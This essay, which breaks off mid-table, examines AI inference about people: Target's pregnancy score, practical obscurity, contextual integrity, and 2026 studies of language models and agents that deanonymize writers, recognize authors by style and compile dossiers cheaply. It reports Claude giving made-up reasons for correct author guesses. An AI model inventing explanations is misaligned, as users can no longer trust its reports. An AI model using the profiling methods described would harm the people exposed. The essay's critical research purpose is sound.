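# Whether AI inference about people calls for new norms of tolerance

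## What it means for a machine to infer something about a person

An inference about a person is a conclusion that someone draws from data that does not state it. People make inferences all the time, as when a neighbor sees a stroller in the hallway and supposes there is a baby upstairs. Software does much the same with statistics, by finding ordinary details that tend to accompany a trait among people who have disclosed it, then looking for those details in everyone else. The inferences that cause trouble concern sensitive traits, which are facts whose exposure can lead to harm or exclusion. These are mainly facts about a person's sexuality, health, politics and past conduct.

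People have mostly protected private facts about themselves by keeping quiet. Silence protects them less when others can infer those facts without their help, as researchers have already done for many traits. Whoever has the inference is its holder, which could be a friend, a stranger, an employer, an insurer, a company, a state or an AI system. One response is to limit inference by law or technical means. Another is to stop relying on secrecy and ask people to be more tolerant of what they find out.

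### The Target case

*How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012) reports that in 2002 two marketers at Target, the American retail chain, asked Andrew Pole, a newly hired statistician, whether he could tell that a customer was pregnant even if she did not want the company to know. Shopping habits are hard to change, but they become easier to change around the birth of a child. Because birth records are usually public, every retailer sends its offers around the time of the birth. Target wanted to reach customers before other retailers did, in the second trimester.

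Target already had most of the data Pole needed. Wherever it could, it gave each shopper a code, the Guest ID, and linked it to her purchases, the coupons she used, the emails she opened and her visits to the website. The purchase data didn't show who was pregnant, so Pole turned to the company's baby-shower registry, where women had volunteered their due dates. Women on the registry bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and at some point in the first twenty weeks they stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc. Purchases of scent-free soap and extra-large bags of cotton balls suggested that the birth was close. Pole used about 25 products to give each shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. In an invented example that an employee gave Duhigg, a 23-year-old in Atlanta who buys cocoa-butter lotion, a large purse, zinc and magnesium supplements and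 a bright blue rug is scored as 87 percent likely to be pregnant. Pole ran the model on every regular female shopper in the national database and gave the marketers a list of tens of thousands of women.

The anecdote that made the case famous is its least reliable part. An employee told Duhigg that a father had come into a store near Minneapolis, furious about baby coupons addressed to his daughter, who was still in high school, and had later apologized by phone because she was pregnant. Target replied that almost all of Duhigg's statements contained inaccuracies but declined to identify them. Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to present the project at a conference in 2010, doubts that the model had anything to do with the girl. Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?*, relays his reasoning that Target deliberately mixed baby products with unrelated ones, so a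 mailing based on the model should not have caught a father's eye, and that the girl may have been placed in the wrong marketing segment. But Target began disguising the mailings only after some women had reacted badly to tests, and Duhigg gives no date for the change, so the father could have seen an earlier, undisguised mailing. The evidence for the model itself is stronger, because Pole described the project on stage.

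No file at Target stated that a customer was pregnant until the company's model produced a score, and the purchase records never left the company. Stealing an obstetrician's files would be different, because a document would already state that a woman was pregnant, somebody would have the job of guarding it, and the fact would pass from someone who was supposed to have it to someone who was not. *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) points out that Target's customers thought they were revealing that they bought soap and lotion, but ended up revealing health data.

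A stolen medical file is usually right, but a woman whom Target scores as 87 percent likely to be pregnant may just like cocoa butter. The statistician Kaiser Fung, whom Piatetsky quotes, thinks Target mixed baby offers with others because many of the booklets would go to women who were not pregnant. Staying off the baby registry would not have protected a shopper, because Target could compare her purchases with those of women who had joined it.

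A large language model can infer things about a person without the registry, purchase database and single-purpose model that Pole needed. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) describes how GPT-4 inferred that a Reddit user was in Melbourne from a single complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn," a traffic maneuver the city is known for.

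### Four points where a rule can act

Pole's project went through four stages, and a rule could have stopped or changed it at any of them.

| Stage | What happened at Target | Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The company linked purchases to a Guest ID | Collection rule | Privacy notices and consent |
| Drawing the conclusion | The model produced a pregnancy score | Inference rule | Proposed penalties for researchers who re-identify people in anonymized data |
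| Passing it on | Pole gave his list to the marketers | Disclosure rule | The US Privacy Act of 1974, which generally bars federal agencies from releasing a person's record without written consent |
| Acting on it | Marketers mailed coupons timed to the due date | Use rule | Laws against making decisions on the basis of race |

Most privacy law focuses heavily on data collection. A company discloses what it collects, and people agree or decline. Solove argues that their consent becomes a farce once the company can infer things the notice didn't cover.

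An inference rule forbids someone who holds data from drawing a given conclusion about a person. Such rules are less common and hard to police, since a conclusion may leave no trace outside the holder's computer or head. The legal scholar Jane Yakowitz proposed the penalties for re-identification. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) cites them to support the broader principle that being able to extract information does not justify extracting it. Ogbogu would address the capability to infer rather than single conclusions, by requiring organizations that deploy large models at scale to audit which sensitive traits those models can infer from ordinary use.

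A use rule forbids basing a given decision on a given fact, even if the decision-maker knows it. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* (Vaniver, 2026), a pseudonymous essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of race, which people and systems can often infer easily. Anti-discrimination law requires employers and others to decide as if they did not know a person's race, rather than trying to hide it from them.

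### Practical obscurity

Long before language models, American judges had to decide whether facts on the public record could still be private. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group asked the FBI for the criminal record, or "rap sheet," of Charles Medico. State investigators had described his family's company as dominated by organized crime. The journalists argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to lose, because court files usually document each arrest and conviction on a rap sheet. In *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. It saw "a vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and a computerized summary in one place. The Court reasoned that if the facts had been freely available, the government would not have needed to spend money compiling them, and nobody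 would have needed to sue to get the summary.

The scattering of the files protected what the government's lawyers called "practical obscurity," a phrase the Court adopted. Facts are practically obscure when finding and combining them takes too much effort. Obscurity never stopped a determined searcher, but the effort deters less committed people, according to Stanford CIS (2013), the university's Center for Internet and Society. One reader of Vaniver's essay recalled a student game of mock assassination that shows how weak this protection can be. The reader found the target's Facebook page, worked out her lecture timetable from her degree subject, and "killed" her an hour after the game began. Her timetable wasn't secret, but hardly anyone would have gone to that trouble outside a game.

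Machines make it easier to infer things about people. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms, because models can now do with little effort what a skilled investigator could always do. Their work concerns identifying people, but the reduced effort matters just as much for inferring traits.

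Inference can also make information less obscure by revealing what it means, even when the information was already easy to obtain. In *On the Right to Obscurity*, Hartzog counts personal information as obscure when it is hard to obtain or hard to interpret correctly. Target already had its customers' lotion purchases in its own database, but the customers were protected because nobody knew what buying lotion indicated. Pole's score was also a new claim about a customer, unlike Medico's rap sheet, which compiled facts that clerks had already recorded.

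### Contextual integrity

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties privacy to the norms of particular settings rather than to how hard facts are to find. A flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting where it occurs. A patient can tell a doctor about an illness without any loss of privacy, but if the same fact reaches the patient's employer, somebody has broken a norm.

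On this view, information may flow as freely as the norms allow, and secrecy is not the goal. In her later article, Nissenbaum describes each norm by five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it moves. A change in any of them can turn a proper flow into an improper one. For example, people walking down a street can see those who see them. A video camera lets someone watch them without being seen, so its owner cannot defend it by pointing out that the walkers were in public.

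The problem with inference is the type of information it produces. A customer tells a shop what she is buying by buying it, and no norm forbids that, but she never tells the shop that she is pregnant. Companies tend to assume that the norms for raw data also apply to whatever they derive from it, so that a firm entitled to know about vitamins is entitled to know what the vitamins imply. Nissenbaum observes that common sense suggests the reverse. If norms carry over at all, those for pregnancy should also apply to data about toiletries and vitamins. Taken literally, that would make much of the weekly shopping sensitive. Solove sees the same problem in statutes that give sensitive data extra protection, because once sensitive facts can be inferred from ordinary data, it becomes nearly impossible to say which data belongs in the protected class.

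Nissenbaum argues that the norms for the source data don't carry over to the facts derived from it, or the reverse. Whether a firm may hold and use a derived fact has to be judged separately, by who benefits, who suffers and what the setting is for. She compares this to a fertilizer bomb, which nobody would defend making on the ground that each ingredient is harmless. She concedes that the method struggles where a technology is too new for settled norms to exist. It struggles more with mouse clicks and GPS coordinates, which mean nothing to people until somebody interprets them and so aren't covered by any norm. A critic can therefore use contextual integrity to condemn what Target did, but only by making a judgment about what shops are for, and people will disagree about that.

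### Acceptance, forbearance and forgiveness

Tolerance starts later, once somebody already knows or could easily find out. The word covers three attitudes.

Accepting a trait means not holding it against someone because you don't think it is bad. Vaniver remembers a childhood in which gay people mostly hid. As an adult, Vaniver says, anyone could see "interested in men" ticked on Vaniver's Facebook profile, until Facebook removed the feature in 2022.

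Forbearance means knowing something, or being able to find it out, and choosing not to look, mention it or act on it. The US Air Force Academy used to post summaries of its honor-code cases on 40 squadron bulletin boards, usually without names, and told cadets to read them only if necessary. The U.S. Supreme Court described this practice in the Medico case and repeated an appeals court's warning that nobody could guarantee that those who knew would stay silent, particularly after their loyalty had faded over the years.

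Forgiveness means no longer holding past conduct against someone while still thinking it was wrong. Another reader of Vaniver's essay mentions James Halperin's novel *The Truth Machine*, in which society copes with the arrival of a perfect lie detector by granting an amnesty for all past crimes.

Each of these attitudes can become a social norm, a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who break it.

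Vaniver, who mostly argues for acceptance, lists three ways to react when hidden traits become widely known: accept them, use the knowledge to exclude people ("purging"), or pretend not to know. For example, a boys' school that can tell which pupils are gay could decide that this is fine, expel them, or adopt something like Don't Ask, Don't Tell, the former US military policy that let gay people serve as long as they kept quiet about it. Vaniver thinks each reaction is sometimes right, and would be happy for a subway system to identify and ban its most antisocial riders. Vaniver likes pretending least, but grants that anti-discrimination law depends on it.

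The list is incomplete. It leaves out forgiveness, and a reader replying to *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* added stalking, blackmail and social scoring, where the holder wants to exploit or steer a person rather than exclude her. Target also fits the list awkwardly, because the company did pretend not to know. It printed an advertisement for a lawn mower next to one for diapers, and an executive told Duhigg that a pregnant woman would use the coupons as long as she thought nobody had spied on her. Unlike a tactful friend who guesses at a pregnancy and keeps quiet, Target hid its guess while using it to sell her diapers.

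Whether tolerance could replace secrecy depends on the trait and on who learns of it. Few people think pregnancy is shameful in itself, yet some of Target's customers minded the company inferring it, so more acceptance would not obviously have helped them. An illness can cost an insurer money however kindly its staff feel about the patient. A friend who blurts out a guess risks disapproval, which a company can avoid by concealing its guess.

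Some would let machines draw conclusions about people and rely on acceptance, forbearance and forgiveness to limit the harm. Others would rule out certain conclusions, either by law or by building systems that cannot reach them. A third group would allow the conclusions but forbid using them in particular decisions, such as whom to hire or insure.

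## What models can infer from ordinary data

Users can ask a language model any question, whereas Andrew Pole's model at Target could answer only one question about a shopper. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of text in which people mention their jobs, illnesses, marriages and hometowns alongside everything else they talk about. From this text, a model learns many links between details and traits that nobody chose in advance.

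### From weak clues to ranked guesses

Researchers call this attribute inference. The input can be a single message, years of forum comments, a calendar or a photo. Few details are conclusive alone, but weak clues add up quickly. Suppose 1 person in 100 has a certain illness, and people who have it are five times as likely as others to make a certain kind of remark. One such remark raises the chance that the writer is ill from 1 percent to about 5 percent. A second remark of the same strength raises it to 20 percent, and a third to 56 percent. Each remark multiplies the odds by five, so 1 to 99 becomes 5 to 99, then 25 to 99, then 125 to 99.

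Adding up clues this way works only if the remarks are unrelated. Someone who complains about a clinic, its parking garage and its receptionist has given one clue three times, and a reader who counts it as three clues will be far too confident. Nobody programs a language model to do this sum, but it explains how a model can infer a lot about someone without a single revealing sentence.

Each new clue about who someone is rules out more people. Lermen and colleagues give the examples of living in Texas, rating *Twilight* five stars and never capitalizing sentences. Many people fit each of these clues, but far fewer fit all three. Lermen and colleagues also cite an older finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that zip code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87 percent of Americans.

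Models usually return their inferences as a short list. *InferPriv* (2026) tests how much private information leaks through AI assistants' messages. A model reads one outgoing message and returns up to three guesses about its writer, most likely first. Each guess has to name a private fact, not just a practical need. If the message asks for a ride, the medical reason for the ride would count, but "needs a ride" would not. The model also has to distinguish the writer from any relatives the message mentions.

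Researchers score the guesses by comparing them with the truth. A strict score counts only the first guess, while a lenient one counts a success if any of the three is right. The truth is hard to obtain because people who hide a trait don't report it to researchers. Most studies therefore use people who have already disclosed the trait somewhere, or volunteers who agree to check the guesses, though neither group is much like the people with the most to lose from exposure.

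This research began in 2023, when Staab and colleagues had language models infer personal attributes from Reddit profiles and compared the models with human labelers. Lermen and colleagues interpret that work as showing that the models' main advantage was their low cost. The 2026 studies mostly support this interpretation, using more data and better models. One of them also compared models with real investigators.

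### What a phone gives away

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested what AI models could infer from the data people give to apps every day. They built an app called Priva-See, which 465 American adults installed on their own phones. The app asked for access to contacts, calendar, photos and location, which popular social media apps also request, and on iPhones it asked for reminders too. It then sent a sample of the data to a secure university computing cluster, where two openly available models from 2024 processed it. The sample contained at most 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, 5,000 contacts, the phone's current location and ten photos.

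The models first drafted guesses from each kind of data. A second step picked out the ones that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. After just under three minutes on average, each participant saw five statements about herself and rated each one. Participants rated 48.8 percent of the statements accurate, 16.7 percent somewhat accurate, and 31 percent somewhat or extremely inaccurate.

Some of the correct statements required little inference. One participant's calendar had an entry celebrating two months on Concerta, and the model concluded that the participant had ADHD. Other conclusions were about people who had never installed the app. The model inferred a pregnancy from an ultrasound entry in one calendar, and it was the participant's sister-in-law who was pregnant. It also guessed from the name of a genetics clinic in a contact list that the participant, or someone close to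 them, had a child with a genetic condition.

In other cases the reasoning was much weaker. The model inferred from a neighborhood's voting history that a participant was probably a Democrat, and it used the neighborhood's reputation for inclusiveness to support a possible link to the LGBTQ+ community. A third of the errors were about income, often because the model treated living in a rich area as proof of being rich.

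The 48.8 percent figure is weak evidence about the traits that matter most here, because it pools them with hundreds of guesses about where people live. About a quarter of the statements concerned location, and 17 percent concerned money. Medical conditions made up 8.5 percent, mental health 2.6 percent, politics 2.4 percent, sexual orientation 1.4 percent and legal issues 0.9 percent. With five statements for each of 465 people, only about 33 statements in the whole study concerned sexual orientation. Nearly a quarter of all statements were also about the participant "or someone close to them," and such vague statements are harder to get wrong than claims about one person.

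Radway and colleagues regard the accuracy they measured as a lower bound, because an advertising company could use stronger models on far more than ten photos. This is reasonable as far as the technology goes. They also note that, in earlier research, data brokers got age and gender right only 24.4 percent of the time. But that research scored brokers on two fixed questions, whereas Priva-See selected which inferences to make about each person, so the figures don't measure the same thing.

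The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and earned $15 each. About half of the eligible people the researchers approached did not accept or consent. Those who took part scored about as high on a standard scale of privacy concern as people in earlier studies, but 29 percent earned under $25,000 a year, compared with 8 percent of the general population. They could also limit what they shared, as long as they gave the app at least ten photos and 30 contacts. The study therefore shows what an app can infer about people who give it access, but it provides much less evidence about people who are careful with their phones because they have something to protect.

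Participants were comfortable with 66 percent of the accurate statements about them, compared with 27 percent of the extremely inaccurate ones. Those who disliked an accurate statement mostly said that the subject was sensitive. One, whom the model had connected with addiction recovery, worried that the statement could expose other people in recovery. So a machine's accurate inferences did not in themselves bother most participants much. But participants saw the statements privately, in a study that promised to delete them, and no employer or relative saw them. Even so, seeing the statements made participants less willing to share data with apps afterward.

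### Putting a name to anonymous writing

Someone who writes about their depression or affair under a pseudonym has already disclosed it, but not their name. A model that identifies them therefore exposes everything they have posted from that account, without having to infer any sensitive traits.

Lermen and colleagues used a four-stage system to test how well models can match profiles that belong to the same person. First, a model extracts identifying details from a person's posts, such as interests, places and writing style. A search then compares the resulting profile with thousands of others and keeps the closest. Next, a stronger model reasons about which of these, if any, belongs to the same person. The last stage assigns a confidence level to the match, so that the system can withhold an answer when confidence is low.

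Because the system may decline to answer, the researchers measured both precision, the share of its answers that are right, and recall, the share of identifiable people it identifies. A system can reach high precision by answering rarely, so they compared recall at a fixed level of precision.

In the main test, the researchers searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 active users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They compared their method with an adaptation of a well-known attack on anonymized Netflix ratings, which matches people using structured data.

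| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, adapted from the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Model-based search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search followed by a model's reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At the stricter setting, nearly all the gain came from having a model read and assess the closest candidates. A larger pool of candidates protected people less than one might hope. At 90 percent precision, recall fell from 68 percent among 1,000 candidates to 55 percent among 89,000, and Lermen and colleagues project that it would still be about 27 percent among 100 million.

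These users were easy targets, though. The researchers could check the answers only because each user had put a LinkedIn link in their Hacker News profile, which a person with a secret would not do. The researchers removed names and links before the test, but years of unguarded posts remained. They also searched only for people who had an account in the pool. If most of the people a real attacker looks for have no account there, a larger share of the matches will be false.

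A second test more closely resembles the situation of someone who reveals only a little. The researchers divided the film discussions of each of 9,781 Reddit users between two accounts, then tried to match the accounts using only opinions about films. At 99 percent precision, they matched 2.8 percent of the users, while the older method matched none. At 90 percent precision, they matched 3.1 percent of the users who had mentioned only one film in both accounts and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

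The same group also tried the method on people who were actually meant to be anonymous. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. An agent, a model that can search the web and follow leads by itself, tried to identify 33 who had described their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right. *AgentDoxx* (2026) tried all 1,250 interviews in the collection, which also include other workers and people in creative jobs, and reported 43 verified matches, or 3.4 percent. Published research probably explains much of the difference in success rates, since a scientist who describes a project is often describing a paper with their name on it. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the real participants, so both counts rest on judgment. *AgentDoxx* therefore also uses 822 invented interviews, each based on public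 information about a known person, so that the right answers are known.

These experiments tested whether a model can identify people who have already said under a pseudonym that they are gay, ill or conservative, not whether it can infer those traits.

### Recognizing a writer by style

In the spring of 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper found that a model could identify her from her writing without a search. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, she describes giving Claude Opus 4.7, then a new model from Anthropic, 125 words of her unpublished draft about a Ukrainian television series. Claude named her as the most likely author, even though she had switched off its memory and was using a private mode. It gave the same answer when a friend tried on his own computer and when Piper used the developer interface.

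Claude identified a political columnist from an unpublished political column, which she admits isn't an impossible puzzle. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. ChatGPT got the review and the essay right and guessed other writers for the rest. Every guess she reports from Google's Gemini was wrong.

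Claude's explanations were often nonsense. One was that effective altruists famously love the film Piper had reviewed, which she doubts. Piper thinks the model picks up tiny habits of style and makes up the explanation afterward. If so, a right answer can come with false reasons, and a reader couldn't tell from the explanation whether the answer was right.

Attempts to repeat the test have had mixed results. One reader of The Argument first got the names of other writers, who turned out to be listed in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted those preferences, Claude repeatedly named Piper. Some people who tried the test with their own prose got their own name at the first attempt, while others got several strangers' names. One blogger with a small following was identified at least 90 percent of the time one day and only about 15 percent the next, with what seemed to be the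 same settings. Saved preferences, an account name or an approximate location may have helped in some cases. People are also more likely to write about a startling result than a wrong name, so these reports can't be used to estimate a success rate.

Another reader suggested that Claude names Piper partly because she is known for asking models this question. That would make her a good first guess whenever the prose sounds a little like hers. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the film review and the novel, unless their style was already close to hers.

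Piper also tried passages by friends who publish little or nothing under their own names, a test more relevant to most people. Claude failed to identify them. For one passage it named two of the writer's close friends, including Piper, and for another it named a mutual friend. People pick up one another's habits of speech, so a model can identify the right social circle but the wrong person in it. Piper concludes that people with no significant signed writing online are safe for now, but expects that to change as models need less text.

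### Dossiers on volunteers

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources that anyone can query online, including commercial databases and services that search past data leaks. Unlike in the deanonymization study, the agent starts with the person's name, and it needs only enough other information to rule out people who share it. Daniel Paleka, Simon Lermen and Florian Tramèr worked on both studies.

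About 140 volunteers let an AI agent investigate them, according to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian security news site SecurityLab. The average dossier it compiled had 12,800 words and 12 photos and cost about $100. The 89 volunteers who read their full dossier and answered a questionnaire rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80 percent found at least one fact that they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and 27 percent rated the potential harm from disclosure as high.

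Some of the findings were painful. The agent compared the dates of one man's two relationships and exposed an infidelity he thought he had hidden well. It linked a volunteer to their father, a high-ranking member of the military, although the volunteer said neither of them had ever mentioned the connection in public. Another dossier mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution. The agent also traced anonymous accounts to their owners.

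The subjects' ratings are weak evidence of how hard a fact was to find, because people can't easily judge that. So the researchers also hired three professional investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, and gave them and the agent the same 88 questions about seven volunteers, covering family, relationships, home and other details of their lives. The investigators could use their usual paid databases and AI tools. In about four hours per case, they answered 55 percent correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average budget of $70, it got 78 percent right and answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had solved.

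The contest favored the agent in some ways. Antipov notes that the investigators could not interview anyone, visit a place or use certain offline sources, which are a large part of a detective's normal work. The contest also doesn't show how they would have scored with more time. The sample was only seven people, all of whom had agreed to take part. But the price gap was so wide that the agent would still have cost about a ninth as much if the investigators had done the same work in half the time.

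The percentages can't be carried over to every sensitive trait, because where someone lives is usually documented somewhere, while their sexuality often isn't. The infidelity and the relative's illness show that an agent can uncover past conduct and health information, but two cases aren't enough to estimate how often it would.

*AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that 42 percent of the volunteers thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, while 14 percent thought they should usually help. The researchers did not release their agent.

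### Facts on record and facts recorded nowhere

These studies mix finding facts that somebody has written down in an obscure place with guessing facts that nobody has written down. The two are easy to confuse, and many results fall between them, as these examples from the phone study and the dossiers show.

| Conclusion | What the data contained | What the machine added |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer's father disappeared years ago | Apparently, a record of the disappearance | The effort of finding it |
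| A volunteer was unfaithful | The dates of two relationships, in separate places | A comparison of the dates |
| A volunteer's home address | A family email domain made from a street's initials and a house number | The decoding |
| A phone's owner has ADHD | A calendar entry about taking Concerta | Knowledge of what the drug treats |
| A phone's owner is probably a Democrat | A location, and how the neighborhood votes | A bet that the person resembles the neighbors |

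A written record can sometimes be made hard to find again. In 2014, as Paleka and colleagues recount, the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt, for much the same reason the U.S. Supreme Court had protected Medico's rap sheet. The unfaithful man has no such notice to remove. Each date was harmless by itself, and some may have come from a partner's posts or a friend's photos. The owner of the phone in the last row has even less to remove, because no document mentions a political party. Only the owner can confirm the guess, and any response, even a refusal to answer, may reveal something.

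A guess is also less useful to whoever holds it. A calendar entry about Concerta is hard to explain away, but a guess about someone's vote based on their neighborhood is easy to doubt, because plenty of people vote differently from their neighbors. In the phone study, about 59 percent of the statements whose reasoning drew on calendar entries or reminders were accurate, compared with 48.8 percent of all statements. The gap is modest, but it is consistent with the other studies, whose best results depended on what people had posted about themselves or one another.

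There is strong evidence from 2026 that models can find and combine information that is already recorded, but much weaker evidence that they can infer a hidden trait from data with no direct bearing on it. Classifiers that are said to detect sexuality or politics from faces or Facebook Likes attempt this harder task, and their error rates need separate treatment. Silence still gives some protection to a person who has never told anyone about a trait, but much less to someone who once mentioned it in a forum post, a calendar entry or a conversation with a relative who may have repeated it.

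### The price of an inquiry

Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each attempt to identify the person behind an online profile. The dossier agent matched the investigators for $16 a person and wrote a full dossier for about $100. The volunteers guessed that a human would need about 30 hours to produce something comparable. 爱范儿 calculates that this would cost roughly $2,200 at the investigators' rates, although the figure depends on the volunteers' guess.

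An employer with 1,000 applicants would have to pay investigators $284,000 to look into all of them, so it would look into a few finalists at most. The agent could look into all 1,000 for $16,000. A government could run the same check on a million people for $16 million, and a jealous former partner, who needs only one dossier, could get it for $16.

When an inquiry cost hundreds of dollars, somebody needed a reason to be curious about a particular person before paying for it. When it costs a few dollars, an organization can inquire into everyone first and use the results to decide whom to be curious about. Many people were protected only because they had never done anything to attract attention, and they lose that protection.

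Checking the results has not become easier in the same way. Nearly 97 percent of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossiers. In one dossier, the agent mistook the family cat, which had a Facebook page, for the volunteer's sister. The volunteer could spot this at once, but an employer with 1,000 dossiers would have to read nearly 13 million words about strangers.

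## How often the inferences are wrong

Someone who hears that a model has labeled a colleague gay, depressed or conservative could respond with tolerance, or could simply not believe it. A norm of disbelief is appealing because it would protect everyone a model labels, rightly or wrongly, and nobody would have to change their opinion of gay people or conservatives. It makes sense if most such labels are guesses that companies and researchers present as knowledge.

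Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) give skeptics their best arguments in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*. They dispute the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything," and they use "privacy nihilism" to mean giving up legal categories such as sensitive data because of that belief. They cite earlier work by Solove as an example of the belief, and his 2026 article also leans that way. Solove mentions an overview of 327 studies that inferred traits ranging from occupation to religion. Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that a long list of successes proves little if the researchers took shortcuts.

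### Conceptual overfitting

They call these shortcuts conceptual overfitting, which means forcing a complicated idea, such as depression, to fit whatever data is at hand. It can happen at three stages of building a model.

The problem starts with data collection, which Engelmann and Nissenbaum compare to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. To infer politics, researchers typically gather everything they can from the social media profiles of people who state their party, train a model on those profiles, and apply it to people who state none. They can do this without defining political orientation or explaining why a person's number of friends should bear on it.

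Measuring how often an inference is wrong requires deciding what counts as a right answer. In a study of Instagram photos, researchers paid online workers to fill in a standard depression questionnaire and used the scores to sort them into depressed and healthy groups. A model then learned to tell the groups apart by the colors in their pictures. A clinician would combine such a questionnaire with interviews, a medical history and physical examinations to make a diagnosis, but the model learned to predict only the questionnaire result. Errors can also accumulate when one inference is based on another. Some researchers use a phone's motion sensor to infer how its owner is moving, then use the movement to infer an emotion. If each step were right 80 percent of the time and the errors were unrelated, both steps would be right only 64 percent of the time.

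The last stage is scoring the model. Engelmann and Nissenbaum ask whether a model "works" if it can tell Democrats from Republicans by the shape of their faces with 72 percent accuracy, and they admit that they don't know what figure would be high enough. Somebody also has to choose a cutoff for applying the label. If the model gives a person an 80 percent chance of having a trait, that person gets the label with a cutoff of 79 percent but not with a cutoff of 81 percent.

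All this damages any claim to have diagnosed an illness or discovered a fact about human nature, but it matters less to someone who only wants to use the inferences to sort people. As Engelmann and Nissenbaum note, American insurers often use credit scores to set premiums. An insurer doesn't need to know why people with bad credit make more claims, as long as they do. Engelmann and Nissenbaum also concede that AI's power to infer poses "unprecedented challenges" for privacy regulation. Showing conceptual overfitting doesn't establish how many inferences are wrong, so the error rates have to come from the studies themselves.

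### Facebook Likes

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had installed a Facebook app called myPersonality. The volunteers had clicked "Like" on an average of 170 pages, for things such as bands and makeup brands. The researchers built a table of users and Likes, compressed it into at most 100 summary variables, and used those to predict each trait. They tested the predictions on users whose data they had not used to fit the model.

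Fewer than 5 percent of the users labeled gay had Liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker and more popular clues. Liking Britney Spears was a moderate sign of being gay, and Liking the Wu-Tang Clan was a strong sign that a man was straight.

According to the paper's abstract, the model "correctly discriminates" between gay and straight men in 88 percent of cases. In a University of Cambridge press release, this became "88% accurate for determining male sexuality." In October 2026, Solove still reported that the researchers correctly inferred people's party 85 percent of the time and their race 95 percent of the time.

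These figures are something else, namely areas under the curve, or AUCs. Pick one gay man and one straight man at random and see which of them the model gives the higher score. The AUC is the chance that it is the gay man. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. (The curve in the name shows how many people with the trait a model catches, and how many others it flags by mistake, as the cutoff moves.)

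Picking out the gay man in a pair is much easier than judging a single profile, because exactly one of the pair is known to be gay. An AUC also doesn't depend on how common the trait is, even though that strongly affects how often the inferences are wrong.

Some of the labels were unreliable too. Kosinski and colleagues counted a man as gay if his profile said he was interested only in men, which 4.3 percent of the men's profiles did. They assigned ethnicity by looking at profile pictures, so the 95 percent figure for race measures how well Likes predict a viewer's judgment of a photo.

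### Faces

A later study by Kosinski caused much more anger. He and Yilun Wang used 35,326 photos from an American dating site to test whether existing facial recognition software could reveal sexual orientation. The software converts a face into a list of numbers, and they trained a classifier to distinguish gay from straight users by those numbers. They used only white people who described themselves as gay or straight. From one photo, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women, compared with 0.61 and 0.54 for human judges. With five photos of each person, the classifier's AUC rose to 0.91 and 0.83.

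The news site Inverse also misread the AUC as a share of correct answers, writing that with five photos the algorithm would get men's orientation "correct 91 percent of the time." Even Kosinski and Wang make this mistake in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, a note replying to their critics. They concede that calling every man straight would be right about 93 percent of the time, and so would beat their model's 91 percent. The comparison makes no sense, because the 93 percent is a share of correct answers and the 91 percent is an AUC.

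Most of the scientific argument was about what the model had detected. Wang and Kosinski thought that much of it was face shape, which they linked to a theory about hormones before birth. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, suspected that it was makeup, glasses, beards and camera angle. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions, mostly about how they present themselves. For hypothetical pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman, they guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, tossing a coin if both or neither did, and were right 63 percent of the time. Adding six more questions, on topics such as hair length and working outdoors, raised the accuracy to 70 percent, compared with 71 percent for the software.

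Leuner's 2019 master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, *A Replication Study*, tested both explanations on 20,910 new dating photos, which were not restricted to one race or country.

| Model | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network using the whole face | 68% | 77% |
| Positions of facial features only | 62% | 72% |
| Heavily blurred photos | 63% | 72% |

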